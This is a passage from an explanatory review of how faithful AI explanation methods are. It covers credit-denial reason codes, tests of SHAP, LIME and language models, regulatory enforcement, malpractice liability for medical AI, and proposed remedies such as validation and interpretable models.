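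Both comparison groups consisted of people who passed, so telling a lender to compare against passing applicants would not settle which reason comes first. The second group is more relevant because it shows what separates this applicant from similar people who got credit. But the commentary describes an average over everyone near the pass mark and accepts other methods only if their results are substantially similar, which a lender would have trouble showing if its main reason changed.

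Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish a feature's effect on the score from what it reveals about risk. Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10% from the rest of the record, and at 20% after learning the applicant's card use. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, and this factor of 2.25 measures the new information. If two fields record the same missed payment, neither adds information once the lender knows the other, although both may lower the score. They state explicitly that this measure is not a reason for a refusal. It would help a credit analyst judge the risk, but the applicant needs to know what lowered the score.

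### Whether the stated reasons matter to the model

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, on the main independent test of commercial explanation tools. JPMorgan Chase, the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth and Flourish Ventures supported the work. The models predicted default from real US credit bureau records, and the researchers selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk was above a 10% cutoff. Five companies used their tools to pick the four features most responsible for each refusal, and the researchers also tested four open-source tools.

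Nobody knew the true reasons for the denials, so the researchers tested the stated reasons indirectly. In the first test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four features chosen as reasons. If the model accepted that applicant, something other than those four features must have mattered. In the second test, they improved the refused applicant's values on the four features and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. They compared this with the effect of improving four random features.

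| How the tool chose the four features | Complex models: lookalikes accepted | Complex models: change in predicted risk | Logistic regression: lookalikes accepted | Logistic regression: change in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest harmful values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, SHAP did far better than LIME on both tests. LIME's chosen features did little better than random ones, and "improving" them slightly raised the predicted risk on average. LIME did much better on logistic regression, perhaps because it uses a linear approximation and logistic regression is a simple model that is close to linear.

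Two of the tools ranked features by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign. The complex models accepted 15% to 24% of lookalikes with these tools, compared with at most 6% with the tools that listed only harmful features. A tool that ignores the sign can list a strength as a reason for refusal. If the applicant in the worked example earned $100,000, income would put them 20 points ahead of people who barely passed, but a ranking by size alone would still put income first.

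For logistic regression, the two tests favour different methods. SHAP did better with lookalikes, while LIME found features that lowered the predicted risk more.

For complex models, even with the good tools, improving all four features brought only 13% of applicants below the cutoff on average, and 15% with the best tool. These models use hundreds of features, so each one has little influence alone. The test also understates the effect of a real change, because a borrower who pays off a card changes several related features at once. The lookalike test partly allows for this, since people who match on four features tend to match on related ones too.

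Blattner and Spiess could not test the denial letters themselves. The credit bureau required them to hide some feature names from the companies, so nobody translated features into reason codes. The study's models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a lender's models would. The results are good evidence that some tools pick relevant features, but they don't show whether the letters would be accurate.

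### Disagreement between tools and between tests

The researchers also counted how many of their four features two tools shared for the same applicant and model. On complex models, pairs of tools that listed the largest harmful SHAP values shared 1.8 features on average, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. On logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 and 1.1. So two lenders could use the same complex model and good versions of the same method and still disagree on more than half of the reasons.

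Some of this disagreement is trivial. For example, one tool may pick payments 60 days late and another payments 90 days late. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 kinds, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, agreement between the SHAP tools rose from 1.8 to 2.25 shared reasons. But broad categories can also hide real differences, and when there are only four, based on the type of loan, agreement is almost no evidence of accuracy. With those four categories, pairs drawn from all the tools shared 3.5 of four reasons, while the SHAP tools shared only 2.8 among themselves.

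Reasons also differ between models. When the SHAP tools were applied to a boosted-tree model and a neural network trained on the same data, only 30% of the reasons matched. Two lenders that refuse the same applicant might therefore give quite different reasons, and both could be accurate, because their models may rely on different features.

Choosing between tools is harder because there is no agreed way to measure accuracy. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures are easy to apply to a refusal. Sufficiency measures how much of the predicted risk remains when the model sees only the stated reason. Comprehensiveness measures how much the risk falls when the lender removes the stated reason and keeps everything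 else.

Suppose an applicant has high debt, a recent delinquency and a short credit history, and a model gives these predictions, with "removed" meaning set to a harmless value:

| Problems left in the application | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| All three | 40% |
| Debt only | 20% |
| Delinquency only | 15% |
| Delinquency and short history (debt removed) | 38% |
| Debt and short history (delinquency removed) | 24% |

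Debt is the better single reason by sufficiency, because debt alone produces a risk of 20% and delinquency alone produces 15%. Delinquency is the better reason by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the risk by 16 percentage points and removing debt lowers it by 2. The results differ because a delinquency is much more serious for someone with a short history.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures test different claims about the model, so an auditor has to justify the choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation. They apply this argument to a US bank's proposed procedure, which fixes the number of reasons and selects those with the largest average contribution under Baseline Shapley. This version of Shapley values fills in missing features from a reference record, such as that of an approved applicant. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley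 Decomposition* (2022) had proposed it for credit denials. For a linear model, it gives exactly the shortfalls in the worked example. Shanklin and colleagues find that the rules on notices justify some of the bank's choices and leave others open. For example, the commentary's advice against more than four reasons supports a short list, but a lender still has to choose the comparison group.

### Models whose true contributions are known

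Researchers can obtain ground truth by building models whose workings they know. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested five explanation methods on models that add up separate terms, each based on one or a few features. The value of each term is its true contribution to the prediction. The models included 2,000 artificial formulas and models trained on real data, including home equity credit records from FICO, the credit scoring company.

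The error measure was cosine distance, which is 0 when the explanation and the true contributions are in the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated.

| Method | Additive statistical model, FICO data | Additive neural network, FICO data |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| LIME | 0.949 | 0.193 |
| MAPLE | 0.962 | 0.270 |
| Partial dependence | 0.795 | 0.761 |

MAPLE, like LIME, approximates the credit model with a simpler one for cases close to the applicant's, while partial dependence varies one feature and averages the model's output over other people's data. SHAP recovered the true contributions almost perfectly, and LIME's explanations of the statistical model were almost unrelated to them. This strongly supports the ranking Blattner and Spiess found on complex models, because the evidence is of a different kind.

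But the test was easier than writing a denial letter. If a term combined debt and income, the researchers added the method's numbers for the two and compared only the total with the true value. An explanation could pass even if it split that total in a way that wouldn't help a lender decide whether to list debt or income first. The researchers also adjusted SHAP's numbers for the average it uses as a baseline, which was necessary for a fair comparison. The test therefore shows that SHAP is good at computing the quantity it is designed to compute, but it can't show which baseline a lender should use.

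All the methods, including SHAP, got worse as the artificial formulas gained more features and more interactions between them. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that ordinary neural networks contain more interactions than their test models did. They also warn that users can adjust a method's settings until the explanation "looks right". Other research has shown that a developer can manipulate explanations to hide a model's use of a protected trait, such as race.

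### Tests by companies that sell models

McBurnett and colleagues worked for Equifax, a credit bureau that sells a neural network called NeuroDecision. The network is constrained so that each feature can affect the score in only one direction, which means a larger overdue amount can never raise the score. The comparison they presented at a 2021 credit scoring conference in Edinburgh favours NeuroDecision throughout.

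Their first experiment tested a shortcut that might tempt some lenders. They fitted a logistic regression to the same data as the neural network, then used it to explain the network's scores. The two models' reasons differed for 95% of consumers. One consumer lost more points for debts in collection than for anything else, but the simpler model gave the reason as card utilization, which was not among the network's top four reasons.

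The 95% figure exaggerates the problem because it includes lists with the same reasons in a different order and counts near-synonyms as different reasons. In an example that McBurnett and colleagues describe as having no reason in common, one list includes occurrences of 30-day delinquency and the other includes accounts 30 days delinquent. The basic objection is still sound, because Regulation B requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored.

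In a comparison of NeuroDecision with an unconstrained neural network, 99.79% of the reasons differed in content or order. The two models made different predictions, so accurate explanations of them should also differ. The result therefore doesn't show that the unconstrained network's reasons were wrong.

The unconstrained network had learned some perverse rules, such as giving people higher scores for larger overdue amounts. A boosted-tree model trained on European loans gave some borrowers better scores when loan payments took up more of their income. If a lender correctly tells an applicant that "amount past due" lowered their score, the applicant will assume that the amount was too high. Under such a model it might have been too low, and paying it down would then lower the score further. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say whether the amount was too high or too low.

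One of the main examples in Equifax's paper partly results from the paper's own procedure. The paper presents a consumer's high loan balance as the top reason code from the unconstrained network, although SHAP showed that the balance had raised the score. A tool that listed only features that lowered the score would have left it out. The paper also argues that SHAP can hardly explain a refusal when the reference is an average score, because some contributions are then positive. But the commentary explicitly allows comparisons with averages, and a lender can simply ignore the positive contributions.

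Zest AI, which sells machine learning models to lenders, takes the opposite position in *Model Explainability* (2025), arguing that Shapley's mathematics is the only defensible way to explain such models. It criticises LIME, "interpretable" models, and the method of removing one feature at a time. It is right that removing one feature at a time is flawed, since the method fails when an applicant has two problems and either alone would be enough for a refusal. The tests on complex models give good support to its criticism of LIME.

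Zest AI took part in the FinRegLab study and cites it as proof that no other approach did better on simple or complex models. The lookalike test supports that claim, but in the other test on logistic regression, the best tool used LIME. It lowered predicted risk by 19 points and brought 32% of applicants below the cutoff, compared with 17 points and 27% for the best SHAP tool. The study does not identify which company produced which results, so a lender cannot use it to check Zest AI's product.

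The company has since run its own test, which replaces the features behind a stated reason with values from approved borrowers, scores the application again and generates new reasons. If the score improves and the reason drops off the list, the original reason counts as valid. In the company's example, an applicant with several recent delinquencies has a 58% predicted risk of default. With no delinquencies, the predicted risk is 27% and "recent delinquencies" is no longer a top reason. On one real model, the average improvement in score for the eight reasons the company reports ranged from 15% to 53%.

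This test is too easy to pass, because in the worked example it approves two letters that give different main reasons. A lender using the average of all applicants would give income as the main reason. Replacing the applicant's income with the $50,000 typical of people who barely passed raises the score by 4 points and cuts the income shortfall from 8 to 4, so income drops to third place and passes. A lender using the other comparison would give utilization as the main reason. Replacing the applicant's 60% utilization with 35% raises the score by 12.5 points and removes the utilization shortfall, so utilization also passes.

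Zest AI could make the test more informative by also replacing features that it had not listed. If replacing any of those improved the score more than replacing the stated reasons did, the list would have missed a principal reason. Zest AI's results show that the stated reasons had some effect on the score, but not that they were the most important ones.

### Language models as explainers

Lenders could also ask a language model to write the explanation. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They first gave the language models a finished ranking of features and asked them to reproduce it. Only one of 3,000 outputs contained an error, but it would have put a false statement in a letter, because it changed delinquencies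 in the "past 2 years" to the "past 2 months".

The researchers then withheld the ranking. The language models saw the borrower's data and the credit model's prediction, and had to pick the four most important of 24 features. Random picks would match 17% of the reference list on average.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Boosted trees, no examples | Boosted trees, two examples |
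|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Without examples, the language models did about as well as chance or worse. They probably relied on general ideas about what makes a loan risky, which would produce plausible letters that did not describe the credit model. Two worked examples helped, especially with logistic regression, but most of the lists were still partly wrong.

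But the scores depend on the reference lists. For logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the borrower's value for that feature, which in effect compares every borrower with someone who has zero on every feature. Neither comparison in the Regulation B commentary uses that baseline, so a low score is partly due to the unusual choice of baseline.

These language models are also well behind the best now available. Using a better one would not by itself solve the problem, because one borrower's data and prediction are not enough to work out how the credit model weighs 24 features. An AI agent that could run the credit model repeatedly might do much better, but the study did not test this. For now, a lender can reasonably use a language model to put a calculated list into words, as long as the lender checks the wording.

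### An accurate reason or a route to approval

Applicants often read a list of reasons as advice. The applicant in the worked example needs 24 more points. Either cutting card utilization from 60% to 12% or raising income from $40,000 to $100,000 would be enough, while removing the delinquency would add only 10 points. A letter that lists "income, delinquency, card utilization" includes none of these figures, and the order of the reasons doesn't show which change is easiest.

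Blattner and Spiess asked companies to find a realistic route to approval within a year for each of the 3,000 applicants, preferably with no more than four changes.

| Credit model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes outside the range seen in a year of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
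| Neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool found a route to approval for 98% of the applicants the boosted-tree model rejected, but it required an average of 235 changes per person, too many for anyone to make. Many of these applicants were far above the 10% cutoff, so approval would be easier to reach for people who had only just failed.

For about 35% of applicants, the reasons for refusal and the proposed route shared no feature. The true share is probably smaller, because the researchers counted closely related features as different. Two companies' routes for the same person also usually had nothing in common. This is less of a problem, because there can be many ways to reach the same score.

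A route to approval is also harder to verify than a reason for denial. A lender can enter a lower card balance and rerun the model, but an applicant might pay off the card with a personal loan and gain much less than the lender predicted. To predict the result of an applicant's actions, the lender must know how one change in their finances affects the others, and a credit model does not contain that information.

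If a lender can give only one list, it should give the accurate reasons. Suppose the delinquency in the worked example is someone else's and is on the applicant's file by mistake. A lender that gave only the easiest route to approval would advise the applicant to cut card utilization to 12%, and the mistake would stay on the file. An applicant who sees "delinquency" can have it corrected, and then needs to cut utilization only to 32%. Accurate reasons also help expose discrimination, which advice on how to get approved could hide.

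A single list can both explain a denial and show the applicant how to get approved if the model has few features, the applicant can change the main ones, and the lender says by how much. Otherwise the two purposes conflict, because useful advice leaves out things the applicant cannot change, such as a past default, while Regulation B forbids a lender to leave out any principal reason. Lenders should therefore keep the list of reasons complete and, where they can find a realistic way for the applicant to get approved, describe it separately, with the size of each change and the result of rerunning the model with those changes.

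## Enforcement and liability when an explanation is wrong

A false reason or a misleading map hurts the applicant or patient first, and they can recover their loss only if someone discovers the error and proves that it caused harm. Since 2023, authorities in Berlin, Hamburg and Massachusetts have made lenders pay for poor explanations, but none of them mentioned feature attribution when describing what went wrong. No published court decision appears to depend on whether an attribution map was unfaithful.

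| Authority and company | Amount | Fault in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin data protection authority, a bank (2023) | €300,000 | Missing |
| Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest (July 2025) | $2.5 million, for several alleged violations | Inaccurate or vague (alleged) |
| Hamburg data protection authority, a financial company (2025) | €492,000 | Vague |

### Inaccurate reasons at a student lender

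Earnest, which makes and refinances private student loans, reached a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General. The Attorney General announced it in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) and set out the allegations and terms in the *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

According to the Attorney General, employees who declined an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used facts about the applicant's education, such as the type of degree and the average default rate among borrowers from the same college, but versions of the menu left some of these out. When the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one, so an applicant who scored low because of their college could get a letter that gave a different reason.

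Better attribution would not have fixed this, because the letter would still have used the wrong phrase from the menu. Earnest's refinancing model started as a scorecard with variables and weights that people had chosen, so either method in the Regulation B commentary could have identified the main reasons exactly.

Earnest also used a model to generate reasons for declining applications. When this model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the application, without any insight into the underwriting model. The model that generated reasons may have used attribution, but the Attorney General doesn't say how it worked.

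The settlement does not set a separate amount for inaccurate reasons, because the $2.5 million also covers claims of discrimination by race and immigration status. The Attorney General may spend the money for any lawful purpose, so the applicants who got inaccurate notices may receive nothing. In practice, the settlement does oblige Earnest to give accurate reasons, because the company must be able to check every reason on every notice.

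### Vague and missing reasons in Germany

In Hamburg, a financial company's software rejected credit card applications from several people with good credit. When the applicants asked why, the company gave inadequate answers, and it accepted a fine of €492,000, according to *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a press release from the city's data protection authority, HmbBfDI.

*Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2026), the authority's annual report, describes the answers as too general for the applicants to follow. In the authority's view, the GDPR requires a company to explain its criteria when it collects the data and, on request, to tell the person which factors decided their case. The company and the authority worked out new wording that would be understandable and protect the company's secrets. The report doesn't mention anyone checking that wording against the model.

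In the Berlin case, a bank refused to give a customer comprehensible reasons for an automated credit card rejection. BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), a press release from the Berlin authority, confirms the €300,000 fine but does not name the bank. Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank and lists, among the provisions it breached, the right to contest an automated decision, which is hard for a customer to use without knowing the reasons.

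In both cities, the customers and the regulator could see the fault by reading the company's replies. If the companies had sent a specific but false list of factors, the customers might never have complained. A company that cares only about avoiding fines therefore has more reason to make its explanations specific than to make them accurate. (The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these rights, whichever is higher, but both authorities stayed far below that.)

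Fines don't compensate the customer, who has to claim damages separately. A court in Bremen ordered SCHUFA to pay a man €1,000 after his score kept him from renting a home and getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. That case was about the automated scoring itself, not a wrong explanation of it.

### What a refused applicant can recover in the United States

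An applicant who sues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can claim actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000, and legal costs. In a class action, punitive damages for the whole group cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If a large bank sent the same false reason to 100,000 people, a class action could win them at most $5 each in punitive damages. Actual losses have no cap, but they are hard to prove.

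Suppose a lender denies a loan and gives card debt as the reason, when the real reason was someone else's delinquency listed by mistake in the applicant's credit file. The applicant spends a year paying off cards, is denied again, and takes a more expensive loan. To recover the extra interest, they have to show that the stated reason was false, that they acted on it, and that with the true reason they would have corrected the file and got the cheaper loan. An applicant who didn't act on the stated reason may not be able to sue in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that plaintiffs need a concrete injury.

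Proving that the stated reason was false normally requires access to the model. A court can order the lender to hand over records, but the applicant must first state facts that make the claim plausible, and usually has only the lender's letter. Applicants can spot some errors, such as "short length of residence" when they have lived in the same house for twenty years. But if the letter gives card debt as the main reason and the applicant does have card debt, the applicant can't tell from the letter that the reason is wrong.

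Even an expert with access to the model may not be able to tell whether the lender's list of reasons was accurate. Regulation B permits two comparison groups, so recomputing the list with one doesn't prove that the lender's list, based on the other, was inaccurate. Cases are easiest to win when the lender named a factor that the model did not use or that had helped the applicant.

Regulation B also excuses inadvertent errors, which include calculation errors and computer malfunctions, if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid them. A lender might call a faulty attribution an inadvertent error, but it would have trouble showing that it had such procedures if it had never tested its attribution tool.

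NCLC reports that the CFPB has said it will largely leave enforcement to others, so state cases like the one in Massachusetts matter more. NCLC also advises consumers' lawyers to keep using the reasoning in the withdrawn circulars, since courts judge such documents mainly by how persuasive they are. A plaintiff could still argue, as the CFPB did in 2022, that a lender must be able to validate a post-hoc explanation. But a judge may well give that argument less weight now that the agency has withdrawn it.

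### The doctor who follows or overrides the AI

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the doctor did not act as a reasonably careful doctor would have, and that this caused the injury. An AI finding changes what the jury compares the doctor with. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented cases, one involving a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed.

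| What jurors learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, which would explain why jurors were more lenient once they knew the AI's error rate.

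The radiologist's routine also affected mock jurors' judgments of liability. In a follow-up using the same case, nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result (Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). The experiment had 282 participants, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

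Advice about treatment has a similar but weaker effect. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added Germans, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer is harmed after a doctor accepts or rejects an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

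| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows, because the patient gets a nonstandard dose in both. American adults and German physicians judged the doctor more favourably when the AI had recommended that dose, while German adults made no clear distinction. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it got statistically equivalent ratings in all three groups. However, the equivalence test ruled out only medium or larger differences, and only 248 physicians took part.

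These experiments varied the AI's advice, what jurors knew about its errors, and how the doctor used it, but not the explanation, so the effect of an attribution map on a jury can only be inferred. A saved map highlighting the bleed would probably make a missed diagnosis look even less excusable. If the AI was right but its map highlighted an irrelevant area, a doctor who overruled it for that reason could at least offer that as a defence.

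A doctor who followed a model's wrong diagnosis might cite a plausible map as a reason for believing it. If the map had correctly shown that the model relied on a shortcut, the patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor should have noticed. But courts compare doctors with their peers, and in the Michigan experiment, clinicians shown revealing heat maps were mostly still misled by the biased predictions. A court might therefore find that a careful doctor could have missed the problem too.

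This gives doctors a legal reason to agree with AI, whether or not they believe it. A radiologist who expects jurors to punish disagreement with the AI may order an unnecessary scan, and the patient then bears the consequences of a wrong finding without anyone suing.

### The manufacturer

Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for an AI error. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

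American patients can sue manufacturers under state product liability law, and FDA clearance usually doesn't prevent this. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device with 510(k) clearance, partly because that clearance depends on whether a device is equivalent to an earlier one, not on whether it is safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked many claims over devices with premarket approval, but few AI devices have that approval.

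Another obstacle is that courts disagree on whether software by itself counts as a product. In many states, a manufacturer also meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, so a clear statement in the manual that the heat map is only approximate could defeat a patient's failure-to-warn claim. A patient who blames the map must prove that it was unfaithful, that the doctor relied on it, and that the doctor would have decided correctly after seeing the prediction alone. The Michigan experiment would help the manufacturer on the last point, because clinicians did no better without the maps.

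The European Union is about to make such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains, but the directive helps them in two ways.

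The first is disclosure. Once a patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For an attribution map, that could include the results of scrambling or deletion tests. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. However, the manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, so if it never tested its maps, it has no unfavorable test results to disclose.

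The directive also lets courts presume a defect, a causal link, or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Courts can also presume a defect if the product doesn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

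Manufacturers will normally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to argue for an unfaithful map, because since 2018 researchers have published tests that expose such maps.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted personal data, but not purely financial losses, so it will not help people who receive a wrong reason for a credit refusal.

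### Why unfaithful maps rarely reach court

Tacconelli and colleagues used invented cases partly because there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, most malpractice suits against radiologists end before trial. Settlements rarely produce a public finding about what went wrong. Many cleared products also have no attribution map, so users can't be misled by one.

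Even when a map has misled a doctor, the patient's lawyer has little reason to mention it. The injury comes from the missed or mistaken diagnosis, which the lawyer can prove with a biopsy or a second radiologist's opinion. Proving that the map was unfaithful would require a machine learning expert and access to the network, and would not normally increase the damages. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that maps do no harm.

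The evidence needed to test an explanation may also be gone by the time a case begins. Some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, but a stored overlay shows only what the doctor saw. To test whether it was faithful, an expert needs the version of the network that produced it, which the manufacturer may have since replaced several times. Earnest's settlement addresses the same problem in credit by requiring the lender to record the inputs and the model's prediction for each application, and to keep an inventory of the parameters of every model in use, so that someone could later run the same model on the same application.

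## Proposed remedies: validation, interpretable models and tested explanations

People who agree that attributions are often unreliable disagree about what regulators should do. Some would stop asking for explanations and demand better evidence that a system works. Others would keep black boxes out of important decisions, test explanations before anyone relies on them, or replace attributions with counterfactuals.

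### Requiring proof of performance

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that explanations can help developers but can't justify relying on a result for an individual patient. Holm's *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023) describes one of the main reasons, the "interpretability gap". A heat map shows which area influenced the model's output, but not which feature of that area did. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume that the model used whatever the doctor finds important. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend instead that developers validate their systems in as many different populations as possible and show that patients do better.

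In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues add that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They also warn that requiring explanations could make devices worse. If regulators approved only models that a simple explanation could approximate, developers would have to use simpler models, which might miss more disease on scans. Doctors could still explore a model by changing its inputs and seeing how the output changes. Neonatologists and parents already use a decision aid this way when a baby may be born too early to survive.

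This remedy depends on trials of patient outcomes, which hardly any authorised AI devices have had. Babic and colleagues would require more of these trials, at least for some higher-risk devices.

Good average results can also hide failures in particular groups. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, describe software that outlines skin lesions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference outline, it scored 0.904 on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin. If 80% of test images showed light skin, 15% medium and 5% dark, the average would be 0.892, which would not reveal the problem to a hospital. Researchers found it by measuring performance separately for each group, as Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, so the example supports more detailed validation rather than explanations. However, only three of the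 24 studies that Fahad and colleagues reviewed measured or tried to reduce bias between groups, and such comparisons are possible only when the data record which group each patient belongs to.

Validation helps least when a patient wants to know why a treatment is recommended. Holm discusses an imaginary system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why this operation is more likely to help her than the alternatives. Holm concludes that validation isn't enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

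That shows she needs a reason, but not that current methods can supply a true one. If she agreed to surgery because of a factor the model had not used, she would be worse off than with no explanation. Holm replies that simplified models can still explain, as the ideal gas law does even though it leaves out much about real gases. However, physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, and doctors do not know this about heat maps. Holm accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet this standard.

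Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think that medicine does not have to choose between validation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, they often enrol unrepresentative patients, and their results can go out of date. An explanation could help developers discard an implausible model before they pay for a trial. This is a good reason for developers to use explanations, but the critics had already accepted that use. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs, pointing out that only specialists who know something of how X-ray machines work may operate them. But those specialists need general knowledge of how the machine can fail, which good validation could also provide for AI.

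### Requiring interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for abandoning post-hoc explanations. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way to know.

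A model built to explain another model can mislead even when their predictions closely match. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An explanatory model could reproduce those predictions fairly well using race, and a defendant who relied on it would wrongly conclude that race was the reason for the prediction. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use.

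This argument is strong against explanations that imitate the whole model, but it doesn't rule out ones that claim less. For example, "The model would have approved you with an income of £45,000" is much simpler than the model and can be exactly true.

The main objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for structured data with meaningful features, which would include most credit files. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. It also leaves less room for typing errors. If staff enter each of 130 factors with a 1% chance of a mistake, the share of COMPAS surveys with at least one mistake is

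$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

In another project, Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid. The algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% in performance, but understanding the results and correcting the data led to much larger improvements. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as a conventional scoring system.

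These examples make the claim plausible for credit but don't settle it. Rudin has worked on financial risk and never found a black box necessary, but large lenders may use hundreds of features and care about very small gains. Suppose a black box lowers the default rate on 100,000 loans from 5.0% to 4.8%. That prevents 200 defaults, and if the lender loses $10,000 on each, it saves $2 million. A lender could therefore have reason enough to keep the black box for a difference that looks negligible in a research paper.

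Companies that sell models have another reason to resist interpretable ones, because they would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone could copy. Rudin thinks only policy can change this, and suggests that companies offering black boxes might have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. This would cost a lender little, because it already has the data, and it would give a figure for each product instead of a general argument about accuracy.

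With an interpretable model, the lender would still have to choose which group to compare a refused applicant with, unless it printed the applicant's points on every factor next to the maximum and the pass mark.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning that a scorecard could use. Babic and colleagues expect a real loss of accuracy here. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes the trade-off as increasingly contested, and favors interpretable models when their performance is comparable. Patients are harmed if an interpretable model misses more cancers than a less transparent one.

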